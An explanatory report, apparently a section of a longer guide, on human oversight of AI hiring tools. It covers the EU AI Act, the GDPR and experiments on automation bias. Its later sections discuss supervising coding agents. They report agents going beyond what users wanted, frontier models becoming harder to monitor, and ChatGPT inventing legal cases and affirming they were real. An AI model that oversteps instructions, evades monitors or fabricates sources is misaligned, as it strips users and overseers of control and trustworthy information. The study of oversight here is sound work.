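### Control, accountability, audit and appeal

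Human control is the power to direct what a system does. A recruiter who sets a tool's scoring criteria and never looks at the results has some control over the tool but does not oversee it. Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, and an employer can have that obligation even for a tool that nobody supervised.

An auditor examines a system or its records and reports on them, usually without the power to change a ranking. Regular log review counts as oversight when the reviewer can change how the tool works from then on.

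Applicants start appeals themselves, after the decision. Appeals cannot replace human oversight, because applicants who never learn that software jumbled their CVs have no reason to appeal.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The European Commission's Expert Group described three forms of oversight in its 2019 guidelines. A "human in the loop" can intervene in every decision, though the group thought this was often impossible or undesirable. A "human on the loop" can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A "human in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use the system.

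At the employer, a recruiter who approves each rejection is in the loop, and a manager who watches average scores by age and sex is on the loop. A personnel director who allows the tool for warehouse jobs but not for senior posts is in command. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-off. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. A supervisor further away can cover far more cases but detects harm to individuals late.

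Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think that describing oversight in terms of loops hides the important difference, which is what happens if the person does nothing. They call a person a gate if the process needs their approval, and a switch if it runs by itself and they can only stop or change it. Suppose a recruiter overseeing automated rejection emails goes home early on Friday. The emails wait until Monday if the recruiter has to approve them, but go out if the recruiter only has a few hours to veto them.

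Baum and Laux describe legal oversight as a corrective role in which a person must be prepared and able to intervene effectively, so a human approval step does not automatically qualify. A recruiter who makes decisions with the help of an AI tool is part of the process that needs overseeing. The recruiter can also be the overseer, but the design must then account for both roles. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the same distinction and concludes that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

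### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible while a high-risk system is in use. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore a backup, and the screening firm should not be able to use it to justify leaving a known fault in its text extraction.

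Under paragraph 3, the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The summary below follows the text Osborne Clarke reproduces.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the screening tool |
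|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | The recruiter knows that unusual layouts can spoil the text |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output | The recruiter has seen examples of wrong scores that looked convincing |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 70 is not a 70% chance of doing the job well |
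| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can move an applicant up the list |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | The recruiter can stop a batch before any rejections go out |

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this list presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, paragraph 5 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and for border, migration and asylum authorities. The article does not set a number of overseers for hiring tools.

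*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) emphasises that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, and that their presence alone is not enough. The Commission took the same approach in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which were open for comment until June 2026. Under the draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who cannot overturn its output.

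### The employer's duties and AI literacy

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It leaves employers free to organise their own staff and sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle. An employer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty would matter if an employer used the screening tool for internal promotions. The checklist for recruitment systems by Punzi and colleagues also covers whether the provider and deployer keep exchanging feedback, so that they can improve the oversight measures as new risks appear.

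Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems of every risk level and has been in force since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient skill and knowledge. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level. The European Union explains in the preamble to the amending regulation that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

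An employer can probably now comply by offering a suitable course, even if the recruiters learn little from it. The change does not weaken Article 26, which still requires competent and trained overseers. But that article does not yet apply to hiring tools, so for now the AI Act requires much less of the employer.

### The draft standard on oversight

The European draft standard prEN 18229-3 should turn Article 14 into methods that engineers can follow. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and gave 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. The table of contents, also published by DIN, has three categories of oversight measure:

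- retrospective review, such as an expert reading a monthly sample of low-ranked CVs;
- alert-triggered intervention, for example when a check detects jumbled text and sends the CV to a recruiter;
- continuous monitoring, which suits industrial machinery better than CVs.

The draft treats this choice as part of risk management. Providers identify risk scenarios and consider the "reaction timeframe". For the screening tool, this would be the time between a wrong score and the rejection email. The firm could lengthen it by setting the software to hold all rejections for two days.

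Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. A person can still set the sensitivity of the brakes in advance and revise it after seeing how the car behaves, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight.

The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The firm could run such a test by planting wrong scores among real ones and counting how many the recruiters corrected. There are also clauses on overload and on the functions an overseer needs. In the screening tool, those functions might work like this:

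- disregard: the recruiter ignores the score and decides from the CV;
- override: the recruiter replaces the tool's ranking with their own;
- reverse: the recruiter reopens an application that the employer has already rejected;
- safe state: the tool stops, and every unsent rejection waits for a person.

According to StandICT.eu, the standard is not specific to any sector, so it may not specify how many CVs a recruiter can responsibly check in a day. ISO and IEC are also drafting international guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was open for comment until February 2026 (DIN's *Information technology* (2025)).

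### Other rules on oversight

| Rule | What it asks for | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Systems that people can oversee effectively; competent overseers with authority | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions | Organisations that make decisions about people using their personal data |
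| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Human management and supervision of high-impact AI | Businesses that offer such AI |
| Memorandum M-25-21 of the US Office of Management and Budget (April 2025) | Suitable human oversight and intervention, trained operators and, where appropriate, human review and appeal | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI |
| NIST framework | Oversight processes that the organisation defines, assesses and documents; a way to override or switch off a system | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

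Of these frameworks, the AI Act has the most detailed list of what an overseer must be able to do. NIST expressly recommends that organisations assess their oversight processes, whereas Article 14 of the Act only implies this through the word "effectively".

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. European data-protection authorities have said that a decision falls outside the article only if human involvement is more than a "token gesture".

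The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the score, even if a person had full power to decide otherwise. If recruiters almost always follow a screening tool's ranking, a court could treat the ranking as the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an employer could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

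### Three hundred rankings a day

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. They need self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. They also need fitting intentions, which means they want to reduce the risk. All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on how the system is used.

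Suppose the employer requires a recruiter to confirm the tool's ranking of 300 applicants a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each applicant. Spending five minutes on each CV would take 25 hours.

The recruiter has causal power if the software allows changes to the ranking and the employer acts on them. If "confirm" is the only button that works, the recruiter has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Even when the recruiter can change the ranking, time pressure can make that power useless.

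The most obvious failure is the recruiter's lack of knowledge. In 96 seconds the recruiter can read the score and the written assessment but will seldom open the CV, and only the CV shows that the software ran two columns together. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, which is where the fault lies in this case.

Self-control suffers because few people can stay attentive through hundreds of similar confirmations, especially when the tool is usually right. Recruiters may also lack the right intentions. If their managers judge them on filling vacancies quickly, they have a reason not to look for overlooked applicants. They have another reason if they must write a report each time they change a ranking but not when they confirm one.

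So this recruiter oversees almost nothing, even though every decision passes through them. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome. The employer therefore cannot fairly blame the recruiter for missing the column fault.

The employer could instead have someone read a random sample of 90 CVs thoroughly, which takes seven and a half hours. If the tool had misjudged six of the 300 applicants, the sample would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. Finding one error would help the other misjudged applicants only if the errors shared a cause that the employer could fix. But if the employer only sampled, no person would decide on the other 210 applicants, and their rejections could count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The employer probably needs both enough recruiters to make real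 decisions and somebody else to check a sample.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists other remedies, such as having people form their own judgement before they see the recommendation, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements.

### Ben Green's objection

The recruiter in this example does little for applicants but helps the employer, which can tell them that a person confirms every ranking. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that oversight rules often have this effect. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed from around the world, twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

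Green criticises human oversight policies because most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it.

A 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court shows how human oversight can give false reassurance. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and that if it may, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

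Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, but the department's leaders had chosen the system, and the chief himself had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes that public agencies justify in writing both the use of an algorithm and the planned oversight, with evidence that the oversight works. Agencies could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

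Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have sometimes caught automated errors. They also argue that people should agree on what makes oversight effective before dismissing it. The AI Act avoids the simplest form of the problem, because its rules on data, accuracy and risk management apply whether or not a person checks the output. Its closest equivalent to Green's proposal is Article 27, which requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures. They must notify the authority of the results but do not need its approval, and most private employers are exempt.

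These replies do not refute Green's point about responsibility. An employer should first ask whether it would accept the tool's error rate if the recruiter caught none of the errors. If not, the employer needs evidence that the recruiter catches enough of them.

### The duty to raise awareness of automation bias

Psychologists define automation bias as using an automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads people either to fail to act because the system gave no alert, or to follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

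Laux and Ruschemeier question why Article 14 of the EU AI Act names only automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. People also show algorithm aversion, trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider of a hiring tool who is worried about Article 14 might design it to make recruiters doubt every score, and they would then discount good rankings. In the Act's defence, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may prefer some human error to a gradual transfer of decisions to machines.

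Their main criticism is that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions, while the employer controls workload, training and working conditions. They propose reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the "necessary support" for overseers includes addressing the causes of bias that the employer controls. This reading is reasonable, but the text does not state it.

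The wording is also weak enough that a provider might think an on-screen warning is sufficient to help people "remain aware". Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it is not, because the article requires oversight to be effective. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), guidance from a German technology association, goes further than the law by listing "prevention of automation bias" among the requirements.

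Enforcement would be difficult under either reading because one wrong confirmation does not prove bias. A court would probably depend on experts to examine the logs. A record of 300 confirmations at four seconds each would make a fairly strong case.

It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. From ten women and ten men, the provider's tool picks three women and four men, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer might reasonably see no unfairness in a difference of one person. The provider's threshold does not bind the overseer anyway, because what is unlawful depends on discrimination law.

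Laux and Ruschemeier want the European standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change with the evidence. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias could partly address their concern. A test with planted errors avoids the dispute over the right answer, because the firm knows which scores it falsified. However, if the firm runs the test before sale with rested volunteers, the result may not show how well a recruiter would catch errors in the 280th ranking of the day.

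## Whether human oversight works

An employer can give its recruiters all the training and authority that the AI Act requires and still not know how many of the screening tool's errors they catch. A measure of oversight has to count both the errors that overseers let through and the sound results they reject. If it counted only the errors let through, a recruiter who overruled every score would appear to make no mistakes.

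### Error-catching as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a faint signal from noise. The theory distinguishes between an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and their response bias, which is how readily they report an error when the evidence is unclear.

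Both are calculated from two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags by mistake:

sensitivity *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias *c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. An overseer with a *d′* of 0 cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. One with a *d′* of 2 and no bias (*c* = 0) would judge 84% of each kind correctly. An overseer with a positive *c* tends to let outputs pass, and one with a negative *c* tends to flag them.

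Suppose a recruiter flags 70% of the screening tool's wrong scores and 10% of its correct ones. Then *d′* is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, and *c* is about 0.38, so the recruiter leans towards letting scores pass. If 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, the recruiter catches 35 and misses 15. They also flag 95 of the 950 correct scores, so only 35 of their 130 flags (27%) are on wrong scores.

Overall accuracy would be a misleading way to judge this recruiter. They classify 890 of the 1,000 scores correctly, but someone who never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly.

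The distinction also helps an employer choose a remedy. Telling recruiters to be more careful may only make them flag more, which raises both hits and false alarms. Showing them the original CV next to the text the software extracted could raise their sensitivity, because they could see the jumbled columns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also uses signal detection, and lists badly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the reasons overseers miss such cues.

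Unfairness is harder to fit into this scheme than inaccuracy. Langer and colleagues point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell which flags were hits.

### Why better systems are harder to oversee

Suppose the firm improves its tool until only 10 scores in 1,000 are wrong. If the recruiter keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates, they catch 7 errors and flag 99 correct scores, so about 7% of their flags are right. They now investigate about 15 flags for each error they find, up from fewer than 4.

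The rates would probably change. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a standardised effect of 1.80, very large), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. In individual studies, making targets rare raised the share people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

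The table shows how such a shift would affect the recruiter. In the last row, sensitivity is still 1.8, but the recruiter is now so cautious that they flag only half of the errors.

| Wrong scores in 1,000 | Recruiter's bias (*c*) | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct scores flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 35 | 15 | 95 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 7 | 3 | 99 | 7% |
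| 10 | 0.90 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 12% |

Applicants are still better off with the improved tool, since 3 to 5 errors reach them instead of 15. But the recruiter prevents far fewer errors than before while reading just as many CVs. The same hours might do more good if the recruiter read a random sample closely.

These experiments did not involve AI, and their results show signs of publication bias, meaning that small studies with weak effects may have gone unpublished. People became more reluctant to report targets when they were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Recruiters seldom learn whether a rejected applicant would have done well, so the effect on them may be smaller.

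If the firm tests oversight by planting wrong scores in a third of the cases, recruiters will come to expect errors and may flag more scores than they would at work. A realistic test would plant very few errors, so it would need many more cases to produce a reliable hit rate.

Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that organisations often adopt AI to improve on the judgement of human experts, then appoint the same experts to catch the AI's mistakes.

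### Two hiring experiments

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a racially biased hiring tool. The 528 participants completed 1,526 scenarios between them. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers had matched the CVs for quality and used names and memberships of student and heritage groups to suggest each candidate's race. All the candidates were men.

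The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them set the level of bias. At the moderate level, the recommendations favoured white candidates about as often as real language models had in a separate test, or favoured non-white candidates at that same rate. At the severe level, all the recommendations for a given job went to white candidates or all to non-white candidates.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants' choices closely followed them, whichever group the AI favoured. When the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. The University of Washington (2025), where most of the team worked, interprets the remaining 10% as a sign that people can notice such bias, but that noticing it is not enough to cancel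 it. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

The candidates in this experiment were equally qualified, so no single choice was a mistake. The discrimination was visible only in the pattern across many choices, which was hard for participants to see because each saw only four scenarios. A recruiter who works through one shortlist at a time has the same difficulty, so somebody else has to compare the results for whole groups of applicants.

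The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result with professionals. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

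One group of professionals decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they did not follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either AI.

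This scepticism did not protect applicants, since distrust of an AI is no safeguard when people distrust good and bad advice equally. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. A slight influence on each decision was enough to change which groups did well overall.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The Joint Research Centre (2025) hopes the findings will inform future standards and guidelines under the AI Act.

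Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap between 90% and 55%. In the American study, little except the recommendation distinguished the candidates. In the European study, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had stated their own preferences before they saw any advice. The screening tool's recruiters have little time to read the CVs, so their situation is closer to that of the American participants.

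### Doctors with faulty advice

A trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 tested people with much more expertise. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

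In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given sound advice from a language model scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These scores cover all six cases, but the faulty advice affected only three. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points per case.

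The model is now obsolete, but the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the result is more about the doctors than the software. Doctors were vulnerable to these errors even after 20 hours of training, which is probably more than most recruiters will get. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

People may be worst at judging AI advice when the AI is unsure, which is when their judgement matters most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Counting each rejection as a flag gives a hit rate of 39%, a false-alarm rate of 23% and a *d′* of about 0.5. This is far below the 1.8 in the recruiter example, although these questions were unusually hard.

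Some people are much better at judging AI advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams that started with the right answer let an AI mislead them only 1.7% of the time, and teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the correct advice 64.5% of the time. A recruiter who already dislikes a CV may be just as hard to persuade once the tool gives it a low score.

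### What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up to the doctors' trial, in which 72 doctors with AI training used advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw warnings, which gave the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and showed a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each piece of advice. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

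The same method would require the screening firm to pay for three more model runs per CV. It also creates a new risk, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. The light would sometimes be green for a wrong score, and a recruiter who had learned to trust it might check less than before.

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forms of this on people who used AI to plan and draft texts. Those who had to examine the AI's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and doubted sound drafts the least. Those who had to consider "what if" questions accepted the most faulty drafts. The differences in over-reliance were statistically significant but small.

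Employers can also hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* did not find the same sign of over-reliance when participants answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. The screening tool could ask a recruiter whether a candidate has the required licence and how many years they have worked in the field, then combine the replies itself. This takes more of the recruiter's time, which reduces the time savings the employer bought the tool for.

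To counter prejudice, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test, which companies often include in training on unconscious bias, uses reaction times to measure how strongly people connect ideas such as race and status. Taking it made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common racial stereotypes. The test takes little time, but the experiment does not show whether the effect would last a week.

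Research on visual search offers a remedy for rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing them to respond more slowly. The only method that worked was to insert short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. Afterwards, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. The employer could similarly give recruiters a batch of planted errors every morning, though they would then waste more time on correct scores.

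A more drastic remedy limits what people can decide. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people were more accurate on certain tasks when they had to choose from options the system proposed. This restriction works against one purpose of oversight, since the right answer may not be among those options. A hiring tool that let recruiters choose only among its top twenty candidates would also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement that an overseer be able to override the output.

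### Invented cases in court filings

Evidence from people with professional reputations at stake is a useful check on laboratory studies, whose participants have little to lose. Lawyers are responsible for what they file and can confirm in a few minutes that a case exists. Even so, courts in several countries have found filings that cite cases a language model invented.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and ChatGPT said the case was real. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of such decisions, had recorded several hundred by the end of 2025.

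Adding more people did not always help. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute found the arguments persuasive enough to look up the cases, and discovered the errors. The two firms had to pay about $31,000.

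In a case the High Court in London considered the same year, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking.

These lawyers would have detected almost all the errors if they had looked, but they lacked a reason to look. The form of the text may have contributed to this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users mistook a fluent style or citations for a sign of accuracy.

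Court records cannot show how often lawyers catch invented cases, because nobody counts the ones they remove before filing. The records do show that such errors come to light in litigation because the opposing lawyer has every reason to check, and the judge may check too. Hiring has no equivalent check, because a rejected applicant normally never sees the tool's written assessment. An invented gap in their employment history could therefore go unnoticed for years.

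### Approving an agent's actions

Supervising an agent is harder than reviewing a document before filing it. If the screening tool became an agent, it might take ten actions for each of 300 applicants. A recruiter who spent ten seconds checking each of those 3,000 actions would need more than eight hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight assume the system gives a person an output to consider. An agent's supervisor instead needs some signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one.

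Most of the evidence so far comes from coding agents, because programmers adopted them early. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask permission before it changes a file or runs a command. In a March 2026 post on its "auto mode", the company reported that users approved 93% of these requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the actions may have deserved approval. Judging the users would also require knowing how many harmful actions they refused.

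Users also oversee agents differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This could be better oversight because it saves attention for actions that look wrong, but it doesn't catch wrong actions that look fine.

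Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment that explained the fault. In the rest, it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

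Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Overseers' stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether oversight works. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, at least when the researchers compared one person's ratings across tasks.

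Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer that measured oversight by counting clicks would therefore reward less effective oversight.

A visible failure made participants more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people quickly become less alert after an agent succeeds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes similar habits among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes the tests.

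Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Delegating work to AI could gradually weaken the skill that oversight depends on. In earlier interviews by the same team, one person described their coding skills as "getting rusty". Before the AI Act became law, a European Parliament opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote similarly warned that people who rely on automation miss opportunities to gain experience.

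### Choosing when an agent must wait

If people cannot review everything, someone has to decide which actions need approval. Under Singapore's framework for agents, organisations should set checkpoints at which an agent must wait for a person's approval, especially before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. They should also check regularly that the oversight still works. For example, the screening agent could look up a candidate's publications without approval but would need it to send a batch of rejections.

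Many organisations already supervise agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

The amount of checking an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. The same paper describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over 1,000 tasks, the first would need 96 more reviews than the second. The system that needed fewer reviews presumably indicated better which tasks needed checking. A buyer comparing agents should therefore ask how much human review each needs to reach the same standard.

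Checkpoints do not help with actions that nobody expected to be dangerous, so people also need a way to stop an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, which is fast for a large company's computing system. But an agent that screens applicants and sends one rejection email a second could send up to 35 more after the recruiter pressed stop, and stopping it would not recall the emails already sent. People also usually take much longer than 35 seconds to give the order. Delaying rejection emails may therefore protect applicants better than a faster stop button.

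### Review by another AI

An AI reviewer can check every action and does not get tired, so developers increasingly use one model to supervise another. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automatic classifier. According to Anthropic's March post, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Those rates correspond to a *d′* of about 3.6, twice that of the recruiter in the example. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because an agent that oversteps its instructions may be easier to recognise than a CV with a wrong score.

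Article 14 of the AI Act requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a high-risk system, so an AI reviewer alone does not meet the requirement for human oversight. The reviewer can still count as a safeguard under the Act's other requirements, and it can help the people who oversee the system. For the traffic light in the second doctors' trial, for example, three models assessed the advice and a doctor made the decision.

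AI reviewers can also have a response bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies signal detection to language models as overseers and finds that procedural traces (records of how a result was produced) shift their decision criterion. An employer should therefore measure an AI reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates, as it would a person's, and measure them again when the format of the records changes. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

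The most promising arrangement may be to have an AI reviewer choose what people check. Suppose that 10 of the tool's 1,000 scores are wrong, and that an AI reviewer flags 80% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones. The recruiter then sees 8 wrong scores and about 50 right ones, so the share of errors rises from 1% to about 14%. With the earlier hit rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 10%, the recruiter would catch five or six errors and wrongly flag about five correct scores, so roughly half of their flags would be right.

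Working alone, the same recruiter would have had to review all 1,000 scores to catch seven errors. With 58 to review, they could spend eight minutes on each in a normal working day and would probably catch more than 70% of the errors. The calculation assumes that the AI reviewer and the recruiter find different errors hard to spot. If both judge by the written assessment without opening the original CV, both will miss the jumbled columns.

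No human would review the other 942 applicants, which again raises the GDPR problem of solely automated decisions. Two of these applicants would have wrong scores. The recruiter could spend part of the day checking a random sample of the scores that the AI reviewer passed, but a sample of 50 would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two errors.

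## Where the frameworks agree and where they conflict

Frameworks with similar aims can still conflict. For example, an AI reviewer that improves oversight may put the employer in breach of the GDPR.

### What the main frameworks have in common

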